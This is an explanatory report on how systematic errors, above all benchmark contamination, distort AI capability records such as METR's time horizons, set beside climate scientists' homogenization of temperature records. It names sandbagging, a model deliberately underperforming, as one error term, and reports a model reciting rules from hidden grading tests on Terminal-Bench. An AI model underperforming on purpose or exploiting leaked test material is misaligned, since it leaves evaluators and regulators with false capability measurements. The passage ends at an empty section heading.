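# Correcting errors that push AI capability records in one direction

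## What a capability record measures and how errors distort it

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. It combines a set of tasks, a way of checking the answers, and a metric, which is the rule for turning a model's outputs into a single score. On most benchmarks, the score is the share of tasks the model gets right. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines benchmarks in roughly this way and adds that researchers choose them as a shared framework for comparing models. A capability record is a series of measurements of successive models, ordered by release date, that people use to judge how capable the models are and how fast they are improving.

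The best-known record comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by the working time a human expert needs. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

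Producing that figure takes a week or two. METR's staff place the model in a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step through a task. The next step is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, computing budget and sometimes extra training to get a model to show what it can do. METR does this on a small practice set, where the staff pick a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times per task on a separate, larger set, look for runs that passed the automatic check without doing the task as intended, and check that the model had enough budget to finish. Finally, they fit a curve relating the chance of success to human working time and read off the time at which it crosses 50%.

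Capability measurements matter to forecasters, regulators and AI companies. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Epoch AI, a research group, used several records to test whether progress has sped up, and found acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. In the European Union, benchmarks will help regulators decide which general-purpose models count as carrying systemic risk, as Eriksson and colleagues explain. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which AI developers name intolerable capabilities in advance and tie decisions about development and release to test results. It can be unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's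 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Price statisticians also use capability records. To measure how fast AI is getting cheaper, they must hold quality constant, and benchmark scores are the available measure of quality. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores and built a price index on it. Tracking each model's own posted price from January 2025 to July 2026 gives a fall of about 7% a year, while adjusting for capability gives a fall of about 40% a year. The average posted price rose slightly over those months, so the entire adjusted decline comes from the capability scale.

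### The measurement equation

Human testing supplies the usual way to think about a score. Classical test theory treats it as a true score plus a random error that averages zero. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, observe that nearly all AI evaluations adopt this model without saying so, and argue that AI systems violate it. Rewording a question, changing a sampling setting or adding earlier conversation can shift a model's performance systematically. They therefore add a separate term for each such influence, and each term may be positive or negative. For correcting a record it helps to sort the influences by sign:

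*y* = *c* + *u* − *d* + *e*, with *u* ≥ 0, *d* ≥ 0, and *e* averaging zero.

Here *y* is the measured value and *c* is the capability someone wants to know. The term *u* covers everything that can only raise the measured value, such as contamination (test questions in the training data). The term *d* covers everything that can only lower it, such as weak prompting or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The remaining term, *e*, is noise from chance in which questions the benchmark contains and in how a given run turns out.

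All four terms are measured on the logit scale, which replaces a score *s* by ln(*s*/(1−*s*)). Percentages compress differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's failures and adds 0.20 on the logit scale, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them and adds 0.75. Errors are also hard to add as percentages, because no error can raise a score of 98% by five points.

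Suppose a model's true value is 0 on this scale, or 50%. Leaked questions add 0.4, poor prompting subtracts 0.1, and the noise in one run of the benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of *n* independent runs is *c* + *u* − *d* plus noise of size 0.5/√*n*. After a hundred runs, the noise falls to 0.05 and the average is near 0.3, or 57%. The 95% interval then runs from about 55% to 60%, which excludes the true value of 50%, although the wider interval from a single run would easily have included it.

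Adding more benchmarks has the same weakness. If each of ten benchmarks has its own *u*, all ten values are at or above zero, so their average is too. A downward error, such as one from bad prompting, may happen to offset an upward error from leakage, but nothing makes the two equal in size.

Published error bars mostly describe *e*. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR got the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks. Although the interval is wide, it doesn't reflect any error common to all the tasks, because such an error would shift every resample in the same way.

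Economists use half of this equation to study how far firms fall short of the best possible output. *Assignment at the Frontier* (2025) models a firm's output as the frontier value, minus a shortfall that is never negative and stays constant over time, plus noise. Averaging over the years reduces the noise but not the shortfall. Comparing firms shows how widely the shortfall varies and how lopsided its distribution is, but finding its mean requires a further assumption, such as that a few firms sit right on the frontier. The two-tier model in Papadopoulos's *The two-tier stochastic frontier framework (2TSF)* (2018) is closer to the full equation because it estimates two hidden influences of opposite direction at once. Two-tier models usually separate these influences by assuming a shape for each one's distribution, and they need plenty of data. Separating them is difficult with a few dozen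 AI models whose shortfalls change as evaluation methods improve, so evidence about *u* and *d* has to come mostly from outside the scores.

### Errors relative to a target

This report has so far used *c* for "capability" as if everyone agreed on what that was. Jo and Wilson argue that a score is evidence of capability only if the evaluator has stated what being capable means. They tested seven open models on tasks from two benchmarks under four different theories of capability. One model was equally accurate on two of the tasks, but a method that accounts for question difficulty estimated its ability to be lower on the task with the easier questions. On the Evaluation Card they propose, evaluators first state what a higher score should mean, and later state which factors they averaged over or held fixed.

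Some argue that benchmarks are engineering tools that need no theory as long as they help developers iterate quickly. That is fair when a team compares this week's version of a model with last week's under one setup, but much less convincing for a record that spans years and several evaluators.

Capability records commonly target one of three kinds of performance. The first is performance under fixed conditions, where every model gets the same prompt, scaffold and budget. The second is performance under the best available elicitation, which a safety team needs to measure if it wants to know what a determined user could get from the model. The third is performance in ordinary use, when people apply the model to their own work with their own prompts.

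Whether a published score is too high or too low depends on what the record is meant to measure. Suppose a model scores 50% under a standard protocol and 65% with the best available scaffold, and completes 40% of comparable tasks for ordinary users. If its developer publishes 58%, that figure is 8 points too high as a measure of performance under the protocol, 7 points too low as a measure of the best elicited performance, and 18 points too high as a measure of ordinary use. Similarly, using a plain prompt is an error only if the record is meant to measure the best elicited performance. If a protocol prescribes the plain prompt, that prompt is part of what the score is defined to measure. Leaked questions inflate the score as a measure of any of the three.

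METR's record is closest to the second target, since its staff adapt the scaffold to the model, though within limited time. It is far from ordinary use. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work because they are self-contained, well specified and automatically scored. Its follow-up research found that performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole. METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Someone who reads the coding horizon as a measure of all research work therefore greatly overestimates AI capability, even if METR measured the horizon correctly.

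Records that gather scores from many places tend to mix scores that measure different things. Third-party leaderboards supply 34% of the scores behind Zhu's scale, the models' own developers 26%, Epoch AI's evaluations 23%, and unattributed sources the rest. People who run leaderboards have reason to treat all models alike, while developers have reason to show their own models at their best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details an evaluator would have to record to tell such cases apart: the model's exact version, the access method, settings, tools, token budget and prompting technique.

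### Errors of level and errors of trend

Even after the target of measurement is fixed, an error can misstate how capable a model is or how fast models are improving. For example, true capability might rise 10 points a year for three years, on a scale where errors add.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Constant inflation of 5 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 10 |
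| Inflation growing from 0 to 6 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 76 | 12 |
| Shortfall shrinking from 9 to 3 | 31 | 43 | 55 | 67 | 12 |

Constant inflation makes every value too high but doesn't change the trend. Growing inflation adds 2 points a year to the trend, and so does the shrinking shortfall, even though every value in that row is too low. If the target is the best available elicitation, evaluators who steadily get better at elicitation will therefore record progress that is partly their own improvement.

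With the last two errors together, the measured rise is 14 points a year, which is 40% too fast. In year 2, inflation adds 4 points and the shortfall subtracts 5, so an audit that year would find the record only one point too low, even though its trend is wrong.

METR's record has examples of both kinds. Horizons grow by doubling, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the line up or down without tilting it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times behind the horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the harsher criticism that METR's horizons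 for 80% reliability are about ten times too long, yet it still concludes that this shifts forecasts by no more than about a year. That is plausible, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or thirteen months if horizons double every four months. An error of that size is tolerable in a forecast but too large for a company deciding whether today's model has crossed a threshold.

An error of trend came to light in March 2026, when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the uncorrected record had overstated growth. The overstatement was modest, about a third of one doubling. That hardly matters across a record of many doublings, but it matters more to someone judging whether progress in the last year was unusually fast.

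Human completion times could contain a larger error. Most of METR's longer tasks have no measured human times, and METR concedes that systematically misjudging their length could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. Their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which would understate the horizons of the newest models most and make the published trend less steep than the true one.

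Changes in the test itself can produce a sudden jump in the record instead of a gradual slope. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. A jump caused by such a change is called a break, and climate scientists use homogenization methods to find breaks in temperature series.

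Two versions of a capability record can rank models almost identically and still show different trends. Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of possible contamination from the set linking older models to newer ones. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models changed. As a result, under one treatment of measurement error, the estimated annual decline in log price shrank from 0.75 to 0.35.

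Even after errors are corrected, equal distances on a capability scale need not mean equal gains in capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, points out that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way degrees Celsius do. The logit scale does not have them either; it only undoes the squeezing at the ends. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A plot of horizons would rise faster as models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range, even if their ability to handle harder tasks rose steadily and *u*, *d* and *e* were all zero.

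## How climate scientists remove measurement changes from temperature records

Most weather stations exist to serve forecasting, farming and water management, which are hardly affected by small changes in how temperature is measured. Climate scientists use the same readings to detect warming or cooling of about a degree per century, so these changes matter a great deal to them. Weather offices moved from city centres to cooler airports. Observers replaced glass thermometers with electronic ones and put up new shelters to keep off the sun and rain. Changes like these can abruptly shift a station's readings by several tenths of a degree. Cities and trees also grew up around some stations, which changed the readings gradually.

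*The U.S. Historical Climatology Network Monthly Temperature Data, Version 2* (Menne, Williams and Vose, 2009) describes the record from 1,218 long-running American stations. It reports about one significant artificial shift for every 15 to 20 years of station data, and the station histories don't mention about half of these shifts. The upward and downward shifts don't balance, so they don't average out across stations as the noise term *e* in a capability score does. Changes in observing practice biased the American trend in daily maximum temperature by about −0.04 °C per decade, while the real trend was about +0.06 °C per decade.

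### Changes that pushed many readings the same way

The time of day when observers reset their thermometers can bias American temperature records even when the instruments work correctly. Volunteers run most of the stations, and once a day they read and reset thermometers that hold the highest and lowest temperatures since the last reset. If an observer resets the maximum thermometer late on a hot afternoon, it still reads close to that day's peak. If the next day is cooler, that reading also becomes the next day's maximum, so the hot day counts twice. Observers who reset in the morning count cold mornings twice in the same way. The effect is large. At Indianapolis, ending the observing day at 7 p.m. instead of midnight raised the average March temperature by 1.3 °F (about 0.7 °C).

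The hour at which observers read their thermometers affects the temperature trend only if it changes. Before the 1940s, most American observers followed official instructions to read them near sunset. Stations have since gradually switched to mornings because hydrologists needed morning data. Each switch replaced a warm bias with a cold one, which added false cooling to the network's record.

Thomas Karl and colleagues published a correction for the hour at which stations are read in 1986. Skeptical Science's *Surface Temperature Measurements* explains that scientists can compute the bias for every possible reading hour at stations with hourly data. Karl's team did this for 79 stations and fitted an equation that predicts the bias at stations with only daily readings, partly from how much the temperature usually changes from one day to the next. Hourly data from 500 stations later confirmed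 that the equation predicts well. According to Menne and colleagues, the correction raises the 1895–2007 trend by 0.015 °C per decade for maximum temperatures and 0.022 °C for minimum temperatures, or about 0.2 °C over the period.

The switch to electronic thermometers, mostly in the mid- and late 1980s, lowered recorded maximum temperatures by about 0.4 °C and raised recorded minimums by about 0.3 °C, according to an early estimate. These errors almost cancel in the daily mean, which is halfway between the two, so the switch would introduce a substantial cold bias into a study of heat waves but hardly any into a study of annual averages. Automated airport stations, which arrived in the 1990s, lowered both recorded maximums and minimums by about 0.45 °C.

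The main problem with measurements at sea was the use of buckets. Before the Second World War, sailors mostly measured the surface temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. The water cooled before they read the thermometer, and it cooled more in canvas buckets than in the better-insulated wooden ones they replaced around the end of the nineteenth century. Scientists therefore raise the old readings, but they often can't tell from the records which kind of bucket a ship used.

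Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, showed that the usual correction is probably too small for part of the record. They trained a statistical model on climate simulations to estimate the global average temperature from incomplete data, then applied it separately to land and ocean readings. The two estimates agree closely except between about 1900 and 1930, when the ocean estimate averages 0.26 °C colder. The standard ocean dataset raises readings from 1900 to 1940 by about 0.34 °C. A dataset corrected with the help of coastal weather stations implies a correction of about 0.70 °C, and the cold spell disappears when that dataset is used.

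A measurement error is a more likely explanation than oceans that were really that cold. Sippel and colleagues compared the gap between the land and ocean records with 602 climate simulations and found that it was far outside the range that natural variability produces. They concede that every current climate model could be missing the same unknown process, but reconstructions from natural archives of past temperature also agree better with the land record.

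The total warming since the late nineteenth century is about the same whether it is estimated from the land data (1.06 °C) or the ocean data (1.10 °C). The estimated warming between 1910 and 1940 depends more on which data are used, because a record that starts that period too cold shows too steep a rise. A temporary error can therefore badly distort the trend over a few decades while leaving the long-term trend intact.

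### Comparing a station with its neighbours

A jump in one station's record might be a new thermometer or a real change in the weather. Relative homogenization separates the two by looking at nearby stations, which share the weather but usually not the thermometer. *Relative Homogenization of Climatic Time Series* (2024), a review of the field, writes each reading as

*X* = *U* + *V* + *ε*,

where *U* is the climate of the region, *V* is the station effect and *ε* is noise from local weather. The station effect covers everything particular to the site and its instruments. It stays constant as long as nothing about the measurement changes, and a break is a jump in *V*.

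Climate scientists first choose a station's neighbours, usually by how closely the stations' month-to-month temperature changes correlate. Changes work better than the temperatures themselves because a break distorts only one monthly change but shifts every later temperature.

Next, the scientist subtracts a neighbouring station's readings from the station's own. This cancels the shared climate *U* and leaves the difference between the two station effects, plus some noise. If both stations' readings have variance *σ*² and their correlation is *r*, the difference has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *r*), which is smaller than *σ*² whenever *r* is above one half. At a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a fifth of the original variance, so a jump that was invisible in the station's own record may be obvious in the difference.

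The standard test for a jump is Hans Alexandersson's standard normal homogeneity test, from 1986. It starts by rescaling the difference series to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For every possible date *v* in a series of *n* values, it then takes the average before the split, *z*₁, and the average after it, *z*₂, and computes

*T*₀ = the largest value, over all *v*, of [*v* *z*₁² + (*n* − *v*) *z*₂²].

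If nothing changed, both averages stay near zero wherever the series is split. Suppose instead that in a series of 20 yearly differences, the first ten average −0.8 and the last ten average +0.8. Splitting after year 10 gives a statistic of 10 × 0.64 + 10 × 0.64 = 12.8. Splitting after year 5 gives only about 4.3, because the second part mixes values from before and after the jump. The statistic is therefore highest when the split matches the date of the jump.

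Searching every date also makes a large value more likely to occur by chance. Scientists therefore compute *T*₀ for thousands of random series without breaks and set the threshold at a value that only a small share of them, often 5%, exceed. When *T*₀ for a temperature series exceeds the threshold, they split the series at the peak and test each part again. They also retest earlier splits, because some may not be needed once they have found others.

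A break in the difference between two stations could come from either one, so comparing a station with a single neighbour can't show which of them changed. Suppose stations A, B, C and D are compared in all six pairs, and only the differences A−B, B−C and B−D jump in 1950. Station B appears in all three and each of the others in only one, so the break almost certainly comes from B.

The last step is to estimate the size of the jump from the differences before and after it, and to shift all the earlier readings by that amount. By convention, the most recent stretch stays unchanged. Many methods then repeat the whole cycle, since some breaks only become visible after the largest ones are removed.

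Under this convention, if today's instrument reads 0.3 °C too cold, the entire corrected series will be 0.3 °C too cold. Menne and colleagues state that the aim is to remove changes in bias, not to make readings meet an absolute standard. In the notation used for capability scores, homogenization removes changes in *u* − *d* but leaves its current value in place, so it can correct a trend but not the level.

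### The pairwise algorithm

For a long time, climate scientists usually averaged the records of neighbouring stations into a single reference series and compared each station with it. Averaging reduces noise, but the neighbours' records have breaks too, which affect the average and then look like breaks in the record of the station being tested.

Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, automated the alternative of keeping every pair of stations separate. For each station, their algorithm takes the 100 nearest neighbours and generally keeps the 40 that correlate best, swapping some where needed so that at least seven have data at any time. It runs Alexandersson's test on every pair and counts how often each station is involved in a break on each date. It assigns the break to the station with the highest count, subtracts that break from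 the neighbours' counts, and repeats until no station has a count above one on any date.

Noise can make the same break appear at slightly different dates in different pairs, especially if the break is small. The algorithm merges dates that are close enough to be the same event, and uses the date of a documented change if there is one in the window. To estimate the size of the break, it uses only neighbours with no break of their own for two years on either side. It needs at least three such estimates and takes their median. If the estimates are too scattered to establish the direction of the shift, it makes no correction.

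At Chula Vista in California, for instance, the algorithm found two significant breaks in maximum temperature. Both matched recorded station moves, in January 1982 and April 1985.

Menne and Williams compared the reference and pairwise methods on artificial data. When the station under test had no breaks but each neighbour had two, the reference method never correctly classed the station as free of breaks, while the pairwise method did so 95% of the time. When the neighbours had no breaks and the station had two, the pairwise method dated fewer breaks correctly (44%, compared with 55% for the reference method), but fewer of its detections were false (6%, compared with 21%). For monthly data with more neighbours, the pairwise method found about two thirds of the breaks and mostly missed those smaller than half a standard deviation. The typical error in a station's trend fell by about five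 sixths. These were the developers' own simulations, and in later comparison tests, regional trends were much harder to correct.

Gradual changes caused more trouble. At Cheesman, Colorado, minimum temperatures repeatedly drifted away from those of neighbouring stations, sometimes by more than 4 °C in five years, and then jumped back. Menne and Williams first tried removing only the jumps, because the drifts might be real, but the remaining drifts added up to an impossible trend. Each jump had been undoing the drift before it, so removing only the jumps made the record worse. Correcting only the sudden change would cause the same problem if a tree slowly shaded a thermometer until someone cut it down.

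They settled on a cruder rule that compares a station's average difference from its neighbours before and after each break and ignores any slope. Part of the drift is then counted in the estimated jump, so the correction moves the station's trend closer to that of its neighbours. At Reno, Nevada, this largely removed a warming trend that began in the 1970s and was probably caused by the city's growth. That warming may well have been real for people living in Reno, and it is an error only if the record is supposed to represent the wider region.

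### Correcting all the breaks together

Even if every break date is right, the size of one correction can depend on other, uncorrected breaks. In this example, three stations record the same climate over three periods of equal length. Station A reads 0.6 °C too warm in the first period, and station B reads 0.3 °C too warm in the first two.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True climate | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
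| Station A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Station B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Station C | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Compared with the average of B and C, station A is 0.45 °C warmer in period 1, 0.15 °C cooler in period 2 and equal in period 3. A's break therefore looks like a drop of 0.525 °C instead of the true 0.6 °C, because B's error distorts the comparison. If the scientist then uses the corrected A to fix B, part of this mistake carries over into B's correction.

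The pairwise algorithm limits this problem by discarding neighbours that have breaks at around the same time. Domonkos (2025), in *Benova and Cenova Models in the Homogenization of Climatic Time Series*, recommends solving for all the corrections at once. The method, which Caussinus and Mestre introduced in 2004, treats the regional climate at each date and the station effect in each break-free stretch as unknowns. For each break-free stretch, the average regional climate plus the station effect equals the station's average reading. For each date, the regional climate plus the average station effect equals the average reading across all stations. In the example above, solving these equations recovers A's drop of 0.6 °C and B's drop of 0.3 °C exactly.

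They still can't recover the absolute size of a station effect. Adding a degree to every station effect and subtracting a degree from the climate would fit the readings equally well, so they can estimate only changes over time. The results also depend on finding the right breaks, which Domonkos considers the main influence on accuracy.

### Documented and statistical corrections

Some corrections start from a known cause. The clearest example is the correction for a change in reading hour. Scientists know from the station's history when the hour changed, understand how the change affects recorded temperatures, and can estimate the size of the effect from hourly data at other stations. Other corrections are purely statistical. An algorithm finds a jump in a station's record relative to its neighbours and removes it, though the cause may never be known.

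Documentation makes small breaks easier to find. A test at one known date can use a lower threshold than a search through every date, so it can detect a shift that the search would miss. But documents usually give the date of a change without its effect on the readings, unless someone ran the old and new instruments side by side for a while.

The first version of the American temperature record mostly corrected only documented measurement changes. These had more often lowered minimum temperatures than raised them, while undocumented changes had more often raised them. The corrections therefore removed much of the false cooling but left the false warming, which made the trend too steep. A separate correction for urban growth offset part of this error, but the trend was still 0.090 °C per decade, compared with 0.075 °C after Menne and colleagues corrected both kinds of change. An AI capability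 record would have the same problem if it were corrected for weak prompting, which lowers scores, but not for leaked questions, which raise them.

The first version also applied one average correction to the stations that had switched to electronic thermometers. When Menne and colleagues estimated the effect station by station, only about 40% of roughly 850 conversions showed a significant shift. Many stations had also moved when they changed instruments, and the average correction had been too large for the network as a whole.

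The two approaches can check each other. Skeptical Science's *Understanding Time of Observation Bias* points out that the reading-hour correction is no longer strictly necessary, because a change in reading hour leaves a step in the station's record. A method that uses no information about reading hours can find that step by comparing the station with its neighbours.

### How much the corrections change the land record

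*An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880* (Chan, Gebbie and Huybers, 2024) revised the pairwise algorithm and applied it to 27,868 stations around the world. A month that is unusually warm relative to neighbouring stations tends to be followed by another, but the algorithm's original threshold treats each month's noise as independent of the last. Runs of warm or cool months can therefore look like breaks. In simulations with 8,142 inserted breaks, the original algorithm falsely detected 573 breaks without this persistence and 1,972 when the correlation between successive months was 0.4.

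Their first revision keeps Alexandersson's test but raises the threshold to match the persistence in each series. For long series with a monthly correlation of 0.3, the threshold needs to be more than 1.7 times as high. The second revision replaces the test with a search over sets of break dates. It scores each set by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for every additional break, and keeps the best set. On artificial data, this method found 3% more of the true breaks than the first revision and raised 60% fewer false alarms.

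Chan and colleagues also ran both versions in repeated passes. In their simulations, the original algorithm corrected only 55% of the breaks it found, because the rest had too few break-free neighbours at the time. The first pass corrects some of the neighbours that had breaks, so a second pass can use them.

They ran each version with 50 different settings and pooled the results. Homogenization raised the warming trend over land for 1880–2022 by 0.16 °C per century (95% interval 0.12 to 0.19), or about 0.23 °C over the whole period. Land temperatures in 2010–22 came out 1.65 °C above those of 1880–1900, so measurement changes had hidden roughly a seventh of the warming.

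This comes from a small imbalance between upward and downward breaks. Depending on the settings, the algorithms corrected between about 49,000 and 81,000 breaks, many in each direction, with an average of only −0.04 to −0.07 °C. But a station has four or five breaks per century, and even four breaks averaging −0.04 °C hide 0.16 °C of warming.

Two other groups reached similar totals. Berkeley Earth, which splits records at breaks instead of adjusting them, gives 1.66 °C, and the US weather agency NOAA gives 1.70 °C. The British CRUTEM5 record, which relies largely on corrections by national weather services, gives 1.50 °C, with an interval from 1.27 to 1.72. Chan and colleagues' interval is far narrower, from 1.62 to 1.69, but this doesn't mean their measurement is better. Their interval covers only the choice of algorithm and settings, while the British one also allows for sampling and measurement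 errors within each square of the map grid, and for early thermometers without standard shelters.

Correcting for measurement changes doesn't always increase the warming shown in temperature records. The bucket corrections reduce it by raising early ocean temperatures, which is relevant to critics' accusation that scientists adjust the data to suit a conclusion.

### What the method needs

Subtracting one station's temperatures from another's removes the climate only if both stations have the same climate. This requirement is easy to meet in the United States, where Menne and Williams found correlations of at least 0.8 for 90% of the neighbours they considered. It is harder to meet in mountains and on coasts. The method also treats any change that neighbouring stations share as climate. If irrigation or urban growth warmed every station in a region at the same rate, the differences between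 stations would stay flat and the warming would remain in the record.

Stations must also change at different times. If A, B, C and D all get the same new thermometer on the same day, and it reads 0.5 °C too cold, none of the six differences changes and the method can't detect the break. The result is worse if only A, B and C switch, because D then shows a jump relative to each of the others, gets the highest count, and is "corrected" to show the same false cooling. The American switch to electronic thermometers came close to this, because about two thirds of stations converted within a few years. The pairwise method still worked because the dates were spread out and many stations hadn't yet changed.

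Domonkos ranks such clustered changes, along with sparse stations, as the greatest threat to statistical homogenization. To find the size of the shift, researchers may then need good records of what changed, a period of parallel measurement, or a comparison with a different kind of instrument. Sippel and colleagues could expose the cold bias in the bucket data by comparing it with data from land stations, which don't use buckets.

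Finally, the breaks have to be large enough to stand out from the noise in the differences, and the stretches between them long enough to average that noise away. This requirement is hardest to meet with early records. In a July 2026 preprint, *Automated Homogenisation of Early Instrumental Temperature Data at the Global Scale*, Lundstad, Dobler and colleagues ran three homogenization programs on 3,632 temperature series, some reaching back to the seventeenth century. One program had to drop the Ulaanbaatar series because it had no suitable neighbour. Two dropped a Sydney record from 1788 to 1853 because no other station was close enough in place or time. The corrected series matched an independent reconstruction of past weather better in France, where stations are dense, than in Southeast Asia, where they are sparse.

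Lundstad and colleagues also warn that Alexandersson's test can produce false breaks near the start and end of a series, where one side of the split has few values. This is a problem for any record in which the latest values matter most, as they do for AI models. The three programs' results differed less from one another than from the raw data, so the choice of program is less of a concern. The agreement is weaker evidence that the corrections are right, because all three programs rely on neighbours and would miss an error that the neighbours share.

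## Listing the errors that raise scores

Homogenization leaves a record's current error in place, so anyone correcting a capability record also needs a list of known causes of error, with the size of each and how it changes over time. Most of the measured inflation in AI scores comes from test questions getting into the training data and from developers choosing which of several results to publish. Training on similar material without the questions themselves, called test-task training, also raises scores, but measuring its effect requires comparing models side by side.

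### Exact copies of test questions

Developers train language models on text from much of the web, and many benchmarks are on the web too, often with their answers. Most developers try to filter out test questions by searching for matching strings of words, but copies get through.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such copies in four recent base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. A base model normally goes on to invent more questions in the same format. Some of these models instead wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the right answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base even reproduced a typo from the original. The input contained no part of those questions, so any model that reproduced them had almost certainly seen them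 in training.

A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer. ERNIE reproduced 96% of the questions in the programming test HumanEval, 85% in the science test OpenBookQA and 80% in GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems. A comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9%, 0% and 0.8%, respectively.

To estimate how much the leaks raised scores, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts every leaked question as answered wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, this lowers the scores of two models by 1.3 and 1.5 points, a third by 5.0 points and ERNIE by 16.6 points, which moves ERNIE from first place to last. The four models come from four developers, so the size of the error depends heavily on who trained the model and not just on when.

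Marking every leaked question wrong must overcorrect, because a model may have been able to solve a question that it memorized. In the published GSM8k figures, ERNIE scored 91.2% on the whole test and 17.2% after this correction. The questions not marked as leaked made up 19.9% of the test, so it solved about 86% of them. If it could solve the leaked questions at the same rate, the leak added about 5 points rather than 74. This estimate is probably too low, since ERNIE may also have trained on questions that it didn't recite. A range of 5 to 74 points is far too wide for correcting a record, and narrowing it requires testing on new questions.

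Leaks can also involve the tests that grade an agent's work. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to carry out on a computer and grades them with tests they aren't supposed to see. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests while solving nine of 63 tasks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without giving any vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An AI judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but an error that appears between two successive versions of a model adds directly to the measured progress from one to the next.

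### How the effect of a leak fades

A single leaked copy of a benchmark question may not matter much. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on web text after inserting multiple-choice benchmark questions between 4 and 144 times each. They kept 10,000 other questions out of the training text for comparison. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on the commonly recommended 20 or so tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, correctly answered 52% of the unseen questions, 68% of those inserted four times and 95% of those inserted 144 times.

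Larger models gained more from the same leak, while more training text reduced the gain. When a small model was trained on twice the recommended amount of text, training on a question 12 times raised its score by 18 points, but the same repetition had no measurable effect at 15 times the recommended amount.

The gain shrinks as models forget the questions during further training. When Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early and then trained on new text equal to five times the recommended amount, the advantage disappeared even for questions that the model had seen 144 times. They also inserted four benchmarks into the training of OLMo-7B, a partly trained open model, and its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of this gain was gone. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, although questions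 repeated 144 times kept a detectable advantage. The paper suggests that this advantage reflects differences between the groups of questions rather than lasting memory.

When Bordt's team kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, the advantage from having seen the questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Questions spread evenly through training also left a larger advantage than those concentrated near the beginning or end. Questions from popular benchmarks are probably spread evenly, since people copy them onto many web pages.

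A model has little time to forget benchmark data that leaks into fine-tuning, because fine-tuning comes near the end of training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when fine-tuned on ordinary examples alone.

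Leaked benchmark questions can make the trend in a capability record steeper or flatter. Questions spread further the longer a benchmark is public, so score inflation tends to grow with the benchmark's age, but training on more text per parameter weakens the effect of leaks. *AlgoBench* (2026) gives a rough measure of the effect of age. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 82.4% of coding problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. On altered versions of the same problems, its score fell only from 44.2% to 40.7%, which suggests that the difficulty of the later problems explains about 3.5 points of the original 18.6-point drop. That leaves about 15 points for greater exposure to the older problems.

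### Paraphrases and translations

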